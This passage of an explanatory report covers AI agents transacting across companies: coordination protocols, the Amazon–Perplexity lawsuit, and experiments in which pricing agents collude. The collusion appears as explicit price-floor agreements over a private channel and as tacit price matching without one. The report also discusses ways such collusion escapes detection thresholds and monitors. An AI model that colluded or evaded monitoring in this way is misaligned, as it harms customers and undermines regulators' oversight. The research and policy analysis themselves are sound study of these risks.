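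A2A's extension mechanism could probably support all six functions, but nobody had proposed an extension for any of them by June 2026. The two researchers thought the gap could narrow within a year.

Even if each company keeps good logs, they may not link an approval to a specific version of an offer. Suppose the hotel offers a room at €145 with free cancellation, and the traveller approves. The hotel's agent then removes free cancellation, and the traveller's agent accepts the revised offer. One log correctly records an approval and the other an acceptance, but neither shows whether the traveller approved the version the agent accepted. Eberhardt and Habiba regard this missing link between offers, checks and decisions as the main unsolved problem when agents do business across companies.

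### A protocol with the record built in

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that answer to different people. Separate companies can exchange A2A messages, as in Eberhardt and Habiba's design, so the paper overstates the case when it argues that A2A assumes a single owner with authority over every agent. But A2A has no procedure for settling a disagreement when neither side can give the other orders.

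Their main example has two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose agents edit the same code. Alice's agent wants to fix a bug in two files that deal with logins. Bob's agent wants to reorganise three files, including those two. Under MPAC they would proceed as follows:

1. Each agent joins a session and identifies itself. A program called the coordinator rejects messages from anyone who has not done so.
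2. Each agent announces what it intends to do and which files it will touch.
3. The coordinator notices that two files overlap and issues a conflict report naming both agents.
4. The agents accept or dispute the report. If they can't settle it, they refer it to an arbiter, who may be a person. If no decision arrives in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files.
5. An agent that makes a change submits hashes of the files before and after. If another agent has altered a file in the meantime, the first hash no longer matches and the coordinator rejects the change.

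An auditor also needs to know what each agent had seen when it acted. Clocks at two companies may disagree, so MPAC orders events with a Lamport clock, which is a counter and not a time of day. In the standard version, each participant adds one to its counter before sending a message and attaches the result. A recipient sets its own counter to

max(own counter, number received) + 1

If Bob's agent has its counter at 2 and receives a message numbered 5 from Alice's agent, it moves the counter to 6 and numbers its reply 7. A reply therefore always has a higher number than the message it answers. But a higher number doesn't show that the sender saw the earlier message, because a message numbered 7 may come from an agent that never saw number 5. So every change, conflict report and decision in MPAC must also state the earlier events it was based on.

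This procedure might have prevented the sabotage in Anthropic's test with three programming languages, because the coordinator would have reported the overlap before the first change.

Qian and colleagues timed a code review by three agents. It took 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds when the agents worked one after another with a person mediating. Coordination time fell from 69 seconds to 3, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the time saved. The rest presumably came from letting the agents work at the same time. A fairer test would compare MPAC with agents that work in parallel and share a simple message board.

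MPAC's record also depends on the coordinator, which receives every announcement and puts the changes in order. Competing companies may not agree on who runs it the way two engineers at one company easily can.

Eberhardt and Habiba found a related difficulty in their own design, Talea, which adds signed records to A2A. Each acceptance contains a hash of the exact offer it answers, which would settle the dispute about free cancellation. In their example, an airline must house stranded passengers in three competing hotels. Since no hotel may see another's terms, the shared record splits into three two-party records, and only the airline has all three. A regulator checking whether the hotels had colluded would need the airline's records or those of all three hotels.

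Prices can also reveal information that the records hide. If the airline asks one hotel for a €120 rate because another has offered €125, the counter-offer contains information about the rival. A filter can approve a fixed message in advance, but it cannot limit what a negotiated price reveals. The researchers do not claim that Talea works better than ordinary messages with equally good logs. They have specified an experiment to test this but have not run it.

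Signatures prove which account sent a message, but not that the company authorised the deal or that the message was honest. Companies can also ignore both designs unless a law requires them to keep such records, as some proposals would.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Protocols cannot connect agents to a company that refuses to deal with them. The most closely watched refusal is Amazon's, which concerns the Assistant, an agent built into the AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. It deals with a website rather than another agent, but both kinds of dealing raise the question of whether a company may shut out an agent that its customer wants to use.

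Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its shop. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

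Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

A 2016 ruling supported Amazon's position. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had voluntarily shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district judge applied similar reasoning to Perplexity. She found that the users' permission did not replace Amazon's, and temporarily barred the Assistant from the shop.

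The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the opinion says that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether other laws might apply, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. On 10 September it rejected a further attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

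Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on how the Assistant works, so a version that works differently could lead to a different ruling. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity is liable.

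The August ruling did not require Amazon to admit other companies' agents. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's cloud division also sells AgentCore, which provides tools for connecting agents.

### Whom a refusal protects

Some of Amazon's objections to Muse serve shoppers, and another mainly serves Amazon. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, both of which could harm shoppers. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, so shoppers see products that aren't based on their history. When that happens, Amazon loses a chance to influence what they buy. Some shoppers may miss the personalised suggestions,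 but a person who sends an agent has chosen to do without them.

A shop that refuses agents only to protect users would admit one that identified itself, never held a password and kept a log of its purchases. Amazon's actions suggest that its refusals go beyond protecting users. It refused Perplexity before Comet's release, and it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether instead of asking only for changes to how Muse handles passwords.

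The other motives may be legitimate. A shop bears the cost when an agent orders the wrong item and the customer returns it, and small shops should be able to choose which services they deal with. The case for requiring a company to admit agents is stronger when the company is so large that customers cannot easily go elsewhere.

Users may also need protection from the companies that make their agents. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser recorded the sites they visited after they switched tracking off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports their claims, which no court has tested. Amazon's refusal would not help these users, since the alleged tracking covers every site they visit.

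Perplexity had a good reason not to identify its agent, because Amazon would have used the information to block it. If a law required agents to identify themselves but let websites refuse them for any reason, large companies could easily exclude competitors, and agents' makers would have a motive to break the law. Identification would be easier to enforce if large platforms could refuse an identified agent only for stated reasons, such as a security fault.

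### Blanket bans in contracts

Companies also restrict agents through contracts. The UK lawyers on Mondaq say that many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use AI agents at all, and that this clause has become almost standard. The ban covers even a supplier whose agent only schedules deliveries or reorders stock on the supplier's own systems and never accesses the buyer's data.

These buyers want to protect their data, not keep out a competitor, and a total ban is easy to write. The supplier bears most of the cost at first, though it may pass some of it on to the buyer through higher prices. The lawyers point to a study in which an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve about 15% more issues per hour. The study measured people working with an assistant, so it is weak evidence of what suppliers lose when their agents can't deal with one another.

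A clause could instead forbid agents from handling the buyer's data without permission, and require a log of any interactions between the supplier's agents and the buyer's systems. This clause would take longer to negotiate, and the buyer would need someone to read the log. But the supplier could still use its scheduling agent, which poses no risk to the buyer's data.

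## Pricing agents that collude with and without a private channel

A company can forbid its agents to exchange messages with a rival's agents, but this prevents collusion only if the agents need messages to collude. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do by using agents that set prices, because economists can calculate what competing sellers would charge and compare that with the agents' prices.

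### A market with two sellers

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs each 10 per unit to make. The price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell. If each firm chooses the quantity that earns it the most given what the other sells, both sell 30. The price is then 100 − 60 = 40, and each firm earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900. If the firms collude, each sells 22.5 at a price of 55 and earns 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.50. Their combined profit rises by 225. Their customers lose 787.50, counting both the higher price and the purchases they no longer make.

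Each firm is tempted to cheat. If one keeps to 22.5, the other earns the most by selling 33.75. The price then falls to 43.75, and the firm that cheats earns 1,139.06 while the other earns 759.38. If the firms met only once, both would expect this and go back to selling 30.

If they meet every week, the firm that kept to the arrangement can retaliate. It knows that it sold 22.5 itself, so it can work out from the price of 43.75 that its rival sold 33.75. It can then sell 30 in every later week, which leaves the cheat with 900 instead of 1,012.50. The cheat has gained 126.56 once and loses 112.50 every week afterwards. Let δ be the value a firm places today on one unit of profit next week. Cheating does not pay if:

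112.50 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 126.56, or δ ≥ 0.53

So cheating is worthwhile only for a firm that cares very little about the future. But if the rival takes ten weeks to notice, the cheating firm collects the extra profit for all ten, and δ has to be at least 0.94 to deter it from cheating. Collusion is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's prices quickly, so it matters who can read a record of those prices.

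The firms could agree on 22.5 explicitly over the phone, or reach it tacitly if one cut its sales to 25 and waited to see whether the other followed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that make collusion stable, including a small number of firms that deal with each other repeatedly and can observe one another, and a credible punishment for cheats. None of these conditions requires a message. Messages help firms choose a price and clear up misunderstandings, but they also leave evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes open communication as the form of collusion that monitors can detect most easily.

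### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can reach high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged last time. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries one at random, and corrects the estimate after seeing the result.

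In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the pricing programs were not told to collude, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment for undercutting. The effect weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four firms.

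According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the programs needed about a million steps to learn. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 114 years to go through that many steps.

Later work has also cast doubt on whether the programs punish undercutting. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same kind of market. They reproduced the high prices and the fall and recovery after a forced cut. But in 960 pairs, a forced price increase set off the same fall, which suggests that the fall was not a punishment for undercutting. Like Calvano and colleagues, they found that a single price cut lost money, in this case in 92% of pairs. However, they also calculated the most profitable way to cheat in each pair, and it raised the cheating program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs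 kept their prices high because they had not learned that cheating could be profitable.

The high prices also depended on which programs were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately, and stopped them from learning further, the rise above competitive prices shrank by 80%. This suggests an alternative to closing channels, which is to keep firms from using programs that have trained against each other. The effect might not last, since Calvano and colleagues found that programs partly recovered their high prices with new partners if they could keep learning.

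### Language models that set prices

Language models are already trained, so they don't need a million steps. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't message each other, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer program.

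The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated the point by telling the agent to do nothing to undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator would have had trouble spotting the difference, because neither prompt mentions cooperation. The researchers report that the results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2.

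The researchers then tested whether the agents' notes helped explain the high prices. They reset games to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the game continue. The agent set substantially higher prices than before. Trying to avoid a price war was therefore one reason prices stayed high, though this does not establish that the rival would have started one.

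Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether pricing agents punish a rival that cuts its price. They copied a market mid-game, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other agent's next price in the copy and the original. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. Even a firm that cares only about today's profit would lower its own price by about 30 to 45% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

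Only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut, out of nine language-model agents that set prices without further training. Most agents that wrote about price wars never took part in one. Several of the other eight charged high prices out of habit. Some of these, for example, changed their behaviour when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should make no difference to a firm that understands its market.

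Tran and Yu trained a small model against two kinds of rival, one that copied its last price and one that kept undercutting it. When they paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, both pairs could earn nearly the full profits of a cartel. The agents trained against the copying rival never punished a price cut, while those trained against the undercutting rival did in four of nine training runs. A log of the prices would not have distinguished the two kinds of agent. An inspector would need access to the agents to run copies of them and see how they respond to a price cut.

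Customers pay as much when a price is high out of habit as when firms enforce it, but the remedies differ. A firm can correct a habit by changing the prompt or the model, while firms that punish price cuts may give up their arrangement only if it becomes unprofitable.

Replacing one of the agents may not help either. In a small pilot study, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna agents in the market designed by Fish and colleagues. Three of five markets became collusive within 30 rounds. When the researchers then swapped in a fresh agent, it opened with a price above the monopoly level. This ended the collusion but did not restore competition. Five markets are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

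### Anthropic's pricing game

None of these experiments let competing agents talk. Anthropic tested pricing with and without a private channel, in games with three to eight agents. Each agent bought the product at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

With a private channel, the agents began colluding in the first round, when one told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. This fits simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where agents with a communication channel raised prices together without being prompted to collude or cooperate. In one simulation, three agents took turns trying a higher price while the other two followed, which they could probably have done without exchanging messages.

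Anthropic then removed all direct channels. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board where they listed their products.

The result shows that agents can coordinate their prices without a private channel, but Anthropic published neither the prices nor the number of games, so we can't tell how much removing the channel helps. If the agents charged 20 with the channel and 14 without it, and the competitive price was 10, removing the channel would have cut the overcharge from 10 to 4. That is a leakage of 40%, meaning 40% of the original overcharge remains. If they charged 20 in both cases, which is also consistent with what Anthropic reported, the leakage would be 100%.

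Matching prices alone are also weak evidence of collusion, because competition pushes sellers with the same product and the same cost towards the same price, in this case just above 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion, so prices presumably stayed higher than that, but readers cannot check this.

The listings board was itself a channel, but closing it would mean hiding prices from competitors but not from customers, which is difficult when a competitor can pose as a customer. A market could perhaps delay or blur the prices that sellers' agents see, though this would somewhat disadvantage honest sellers who use those prices to compete.

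Closing the private channel also removed a source of evidence. With the channel open, an interaction log would have contained the agents' agreement on price floors, in plain English, by the third round, but after Anthropic closed it, a log would have contained only prices. Someone who wants to prosecute collusion may therefore prefer agents to have a channel that investigators can read, provided the agents keep using it openly.

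### Public rules with enforced penalties

If agents can collude through prices alone, a regulator can try to make collusion unprofitable instead. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a written ban and with no governance.

In their experiment, two firms each make two products, A and B, up to a total of 100 units per round. Prices fall as total output rises, as in the worked example. Each firm is run by an agent that sees the quantities, prices, profits and market shares from the last 30 rounds and chooses quantities to maximise long-run profit. The agents cannot message each other.

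The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that one mostly makes A and the other mostly makes B. Lin and colleagues observed this in 2024, in the experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate. One firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. Even without collusion, each firm would therefore specialise somewhat, making about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled on about 80 and 5.

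The researchers measure specialisation by how unequal a firm's two outputs are. With two products, this is the gap between the outputs divided by their total. In this example it is (80 − 5) / 85 = 0.88, compared with 0.27 under competition. They also measure concentration, which is how far one firm dominates each product. They then place each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Specialisation more than two and a half times the competitive level is enough for tier 4, so outputs of 80 and 5 would count as severe.

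They tested three ways of governing the firms:

- With no governance, the prompt only described the market and the goal.
- With a written ban, the prompt also prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output.
- With enforced rules, a separate system watched the market, recorded violations and imposed penalties.

The enforced rules worked as follows:

1. Before the first round, the system published a file of rules. It listed the statuses a firm could have (active, warned, fined, credited or suspended), what moved a firm from one to another, and the penalties.
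2. In each round, a program called the Oracle checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output in the same direction at once, or one firm dominating a product. The Oracle was ordinary code with fixed thresholds, so an agent could not persuade it of anything.
3. When the data crossed a threshold, the Oracle opened a case, and the published rules determined the response.
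4. A second program, the Controller, checked that the rules allowed this response and carried it out. A firm first received a warning and then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was a suspension, during which it could sell nothing.
5. The Controller entered every decision in a log that allowed additions but no changes. Each entry carried a hash that identified the version of the rules in force.
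6. At the start of the next round, each agent's prompt contained a notice with its own status, its rival's status, any fines it had paid and advice on how to recover its standing. Two rounds of good conduct could earn a credit that reduced a fine.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tested each model against itself and each of the others, for six pairings. They ran each pairing 15 times under each form of governance, which gave 90 runs per form and 270 in all.

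| Result | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall. It helped when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, lowering the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules lowered the average in all six pairings. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so buying agents from different makers did not reduce collusion here.

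### Whether the record or the penalties did the work

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain their result through deterrence. A firm will stop colluding if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain. In the market with two sellers, collusion raises each firm's profit by 112.50 a round. A fine of 35% of the collusive profit would be 354, so it would deter the firms if the chance of a fine in any round were at least 32%. A fine equal to the whole profit would deter them if the chance were at least 11%. With a written ban and no fine, even certain detection would not deter a firm that cares only about profit.

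The experiment somewhat supports the view that penalties mattered. The written ban also included a warning that agents' communications and production decisions might be monitored, which had almost no effect. But no monitor ever contacted the agents, so they had little reason to believe the warning. The experiment therefore tested a vague threat of recording, not a record that agents know exists and that somebody acts on.

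Unlike the ban, the enforced rules included a working detector, a notice in every round, penalties, and specific advice to "diversify across commodities", and any of these could have contributed to the difference in results. A fourth group of agents that received the same notices without any fines would show how much the fines added. Its conditions would also resemble those of many real transparency regimes, in which someone records and reports conduct but cannot punish it.

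The number of penalties suggests that publishing the rules was not enough to deter the agents. Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 runs. The agents more likely changed course after receiving a warning or fine, and some barely changed at all. By round 25 of one run, a firm running on GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in fines and still had no clean rounds.

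Other evidence suggests that penalties reduce collusion, at least among programs that learn from rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with Q-learning programs on competing platforms. When the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward of any program that charged more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, approaching zero as the penalty grew. These programs could not read a rule or a notice, so the penalty must have caused the change.

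Still, neither system could have imposed penalties without a record of what the firms did. In both cases, the useful record was of the agents' actions, since they exchanged no messages. In the earlier model, d, the share of harm that recording prevents, is higher when somebody uses the record to impose a penalty.

The measured improvement may also overstate the benefit to customers. The Oracle penalised specialisation and concentration, and the researchers used the same two quantities to measure collusion. Two firms could score well on both measures by making some of each product while keeping total output low and prices high. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that drop, and the main results do not include prices.

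The collusion in the worked market would be hard for this system to catch. The two firms sell equal amounts of a single product whether they compete or collude, so neither specialisation nor concentration changes. Detecting the collusion would require knowing that the competitive quantity is 30, not 22.5, and regulators often lack the good information about costs and demand needed to work that out. The researchers warn that agents might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

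### From simulated markets to real ones

These experiments show what agents can do in conditions that favour collusion. There are only a few sellers, who never change, costs are stable, and each agent sees exactly what the others charge. Evidence from fuel and rental markets is a more direct guide to what happens outside the laboratory.

Tacit collusion seems to weaken quickly as the number of sellers grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), groups of three patient language-model agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, groups of four 11% more and groups of five 3% more. A private channel might help larger groups sustain collusion, as Anthropic's games with up to eight agents suggest. If so, closing channels would do more good in markets with many sellers than in markets with two, but no experiment described here has measured this directly.

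The same study found that language models and Q-learning programs failed to collude with each other over 1,000 rounds and kept prices near competitive levels. Mixing different language models did not prevent collusion in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Variety may therefore protect customers only when the agents work in very different ways.

New competitors can also break up collusion, but most simulations exclude them. Idowu and colleagues cite research on the French mobile phone market, where three companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012. The incumbents then launched their own low-cost brands.

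The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing, so the older experiments may reveal little about present markets. Language models are closer to what some companies have begun to adopt. Fish and colleagues mention generative AI pricing tools at Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. A company that adopts such a tool does not necessarily let an agent set prices unsupervised.

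Companies that use pricing agents will probably adjust the agents' prompts to increase profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimizing prompts automatically made tacit collusion more stable, and that agents with the optimized prompts also colluded in simulated markets with different demand. These prompts contained advice on keeping price differences steady and avoiding ties. An inspector who could read successive versions of a prompt might notice such advice, even if the agents had never exchanged messages.

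## Rules on price information and pricing software in real markets

Governments have tried both policies on prices. Some have made sellers' prices public, and others have stopped sellers from sharing them or using software that shares them. The results suggest that the effect of publishing prices depends heavily on whether buyers or rival sellers learn more from it.

### Concrete prices in Denmark

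Danish concrete producers used to publish list prices but give their customers large confidential discounts. The Competition Council, the national antitrust authority, thought this secrecy weakened competition. In October 1993 it decided to publish the actual prices individual producers charged, so that building contractors could shop around. But average prices for the published grades of concrete rose by 15 to 20% in less than a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2%, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997).

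The Council collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions. About once a quarter, it published each plant's list price, average price and the average of its five lowest prices, with a lag of about three months. The first figures came out on 8 April 1994. At four plants serving the Aarhus area in Denmark, prices rose by 20 to 25% between April and July and then stayed near the new level. The plants' prices had varied by up to 30% around their average early in the period, but by the end they were within about 2 to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

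A building boom does not explain the increase well. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved in 1994, and cement became cheaper.

Albaek and colleagues think the Council made tacit collusion easier for the producers by publishing their invoice prices, because rivals could then see how far each producer discounted and respond. The producers could not easily have arranged this themselves, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association. The Council's figures came from invoices, so everyone could trust them.

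The regional pattern fits this explanation. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council sampled only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the sampled plants were too far apart to compete much. However, the researchers had no figures from before 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing, so they could not rule out other causes. They also cite studies of American railways, which found that grain freight rates rose after Congress required railways to disclose their contract terms.

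The Council stopped publishing in 1996. It acknowledged that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because the actual prices had gone up.

### Fuel prices in Germany

Germany publishes far more price data than Denmark did, and much faster. Since 31 August 2013, petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, the unit passes the data to price-comparison apps and other services that pass it on to drivers.

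*When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) combines a model of the market with detailed data on prices, sellers and consumers' knowledge. An earlier version, *Whom to inform about prices* (2023), compares two fuels whose buyers differed in how well they knew prices before disclosure. Disclosure lowered prices more for the fuel where fewer buyers had been well informed beforehand.

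For example, suppose two neighbouring stations each sell 1,100 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, and so each earn €110. Drivers who compare prices buy 200 of the 2,200 litres, half from each station. A station that cuts its price by one cent wins all 200, so it sells 1,200 litres at a margin of 9 cents and earns €108, which is €2 less than before. Now suppose an app persuades more drivers to compare prices, and the drivers who compare buy 600 of the 2,200 litres. The same cut then raises the station's sales to 1,400 litres and its profit to €126.

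But the rival can read the app too. If it matches the cut at once, the first station sells 1,100 litres at 9 cents and earns only €99. Assume that sales are even over 24 hours and that prices return to normal the next day. If the rival matches after a fraction t of the day, the cut pays when:

126t + 99(1 − t) > 110, or t > 0.41

The rival must therefore take about ten hours to respond. Publishing prices gives each station a reason to cut its price, because drivers will see the cut, but the reason is weaker because the rival will see it too.

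Before 2013, German stations already displayed their prices on large signs that nearby rivals could read, so drivers probably learned more from the new system than the stations did. In Denmark, producers learned about discounts that had been secret. The data was also less useful to Danish buyers, because a contractor who reads a three-month-old invoice has no right to the same discount, while a driver who sees a low price can go and pay it. These differences may explain why prices moved in opposite directions, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

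Not everyone in the trade agrees that disclosure helped. Jürgen Doetsch, who manages a German company with 100 stations, told an industry conference that average prices had not changed meaningfully, Forecourt Trader reports. He also described automated systems that monitor nearby stations' prices. His view does not come from a controlled comparison, but the fast responses he describes are what make a price cut unprofitable in the example.

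### Pricing software at German stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the stations to estimate the software's effect on margins.

Stations do not announce that they use such software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software became widely available.

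Simply comparing stations with and without the software would still be misleading, because a station might adopt it for a reason that also affects its margin, such as a new competitor. So the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by its brand's headquarters, which probably has little to do with conditions at any one station.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues report that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with a local competitor. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, who later revised that estimate. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarize the research in *Algorithmic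 Pricing and Competition* and conclude that the software may have softened competition.

These stations did not need one another's private data, because the law made every price public. The researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not see the programs, so they could not identify the mechanism. But the findings suggest that price information that once helped drivers can help sellers more when their software reads it faster.

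In April 2026, Germany introduced a rule to make fuel stations change their prices less often. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026), which studies the reform, reports that stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day by early 2026. The new rule resembles an Austrian one that lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon. Rengier and Preetz explain in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (2026) that the German rule carries fines of up to €100,000 and is meant to ensure that drivers benefit when crude oil gets cheaper.

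*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* compares the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it, and finds that the rule made it easier to search for a low price but raised average margins. A station that cannot raise its price until the next noon may choose a high one to be safe. Two weeks is too short a period to judge the rule by, especially when energy costs are high.

Germany also left out a useful part of the Austrian scheme. Austria publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to charge less to appear on the list. Rivals get less information, and drivers lose little because few want to find an expensive station.

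### RealPage and landlords' private data

RealPage is the largest US supplier of commercial software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, recommended rents to landlords based on information that their competitors would normally keep from them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), this included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The data came from the programs that landlords use to run their buildings.

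In August 2024 the department and several states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added six property management companies to the case. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords broke antitrust law both by agreeing to share sensitive data and by agreeing to use software that aligned their prices. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that rivals without similar data from landlords could not compete.

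Some of the alleged harm came from the software's design. It calculated a range of market rents and could recommend a rent above that range but not below it. If the range was $1,500 to $2,000, a landlord with many empty flats might have done best to ask $1,400, but the software would not have recommended it. The complaint also alleges that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings of RealPage's users.

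RealPage settled in November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguish between training the software's models and running the software to recommend a rent:

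| Data | Recommending a rent | Training the models |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own records | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public asking rents | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rivals' private data from active leases | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rivals' private data at least 12 months old, from leases that have ended | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, within limits |

One limit on training is that RealPage's existing models may not identify effects in any area smaller than a state, and its new models may not do so for any area smaller than the whole country. RealPage can therefore use old data to model how tenants generally respond to a renewal offer, but not what flats in one neighbourhood are worth.

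The main exception for recommendations is for landlords with new buildings. If a landlord has less than two years of records for a building and no comparable building elsewhere, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same outside data for two competing buildings.

The settlement also requires that landlords be free to reject any of the software's recommendations. If the software can recommend rents up to 10% above the top of the market range, landlords must be able to let it recommend rents up to 10% below the bottom. In the example above, the limits would be $1,350 and $2,200. RealPage may no longer survey landlords for private data or lead discussions among them about pricing strategy.

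A monitor will check compliance for three years and can inspect RealPage's code, its records and how it trains its models. The monitor's reports go to the government, which must generally keep them within the executive branch except in legal proceedings. The settlement combines a restriction on what rivals can learn with a record that a public authority can inspect.

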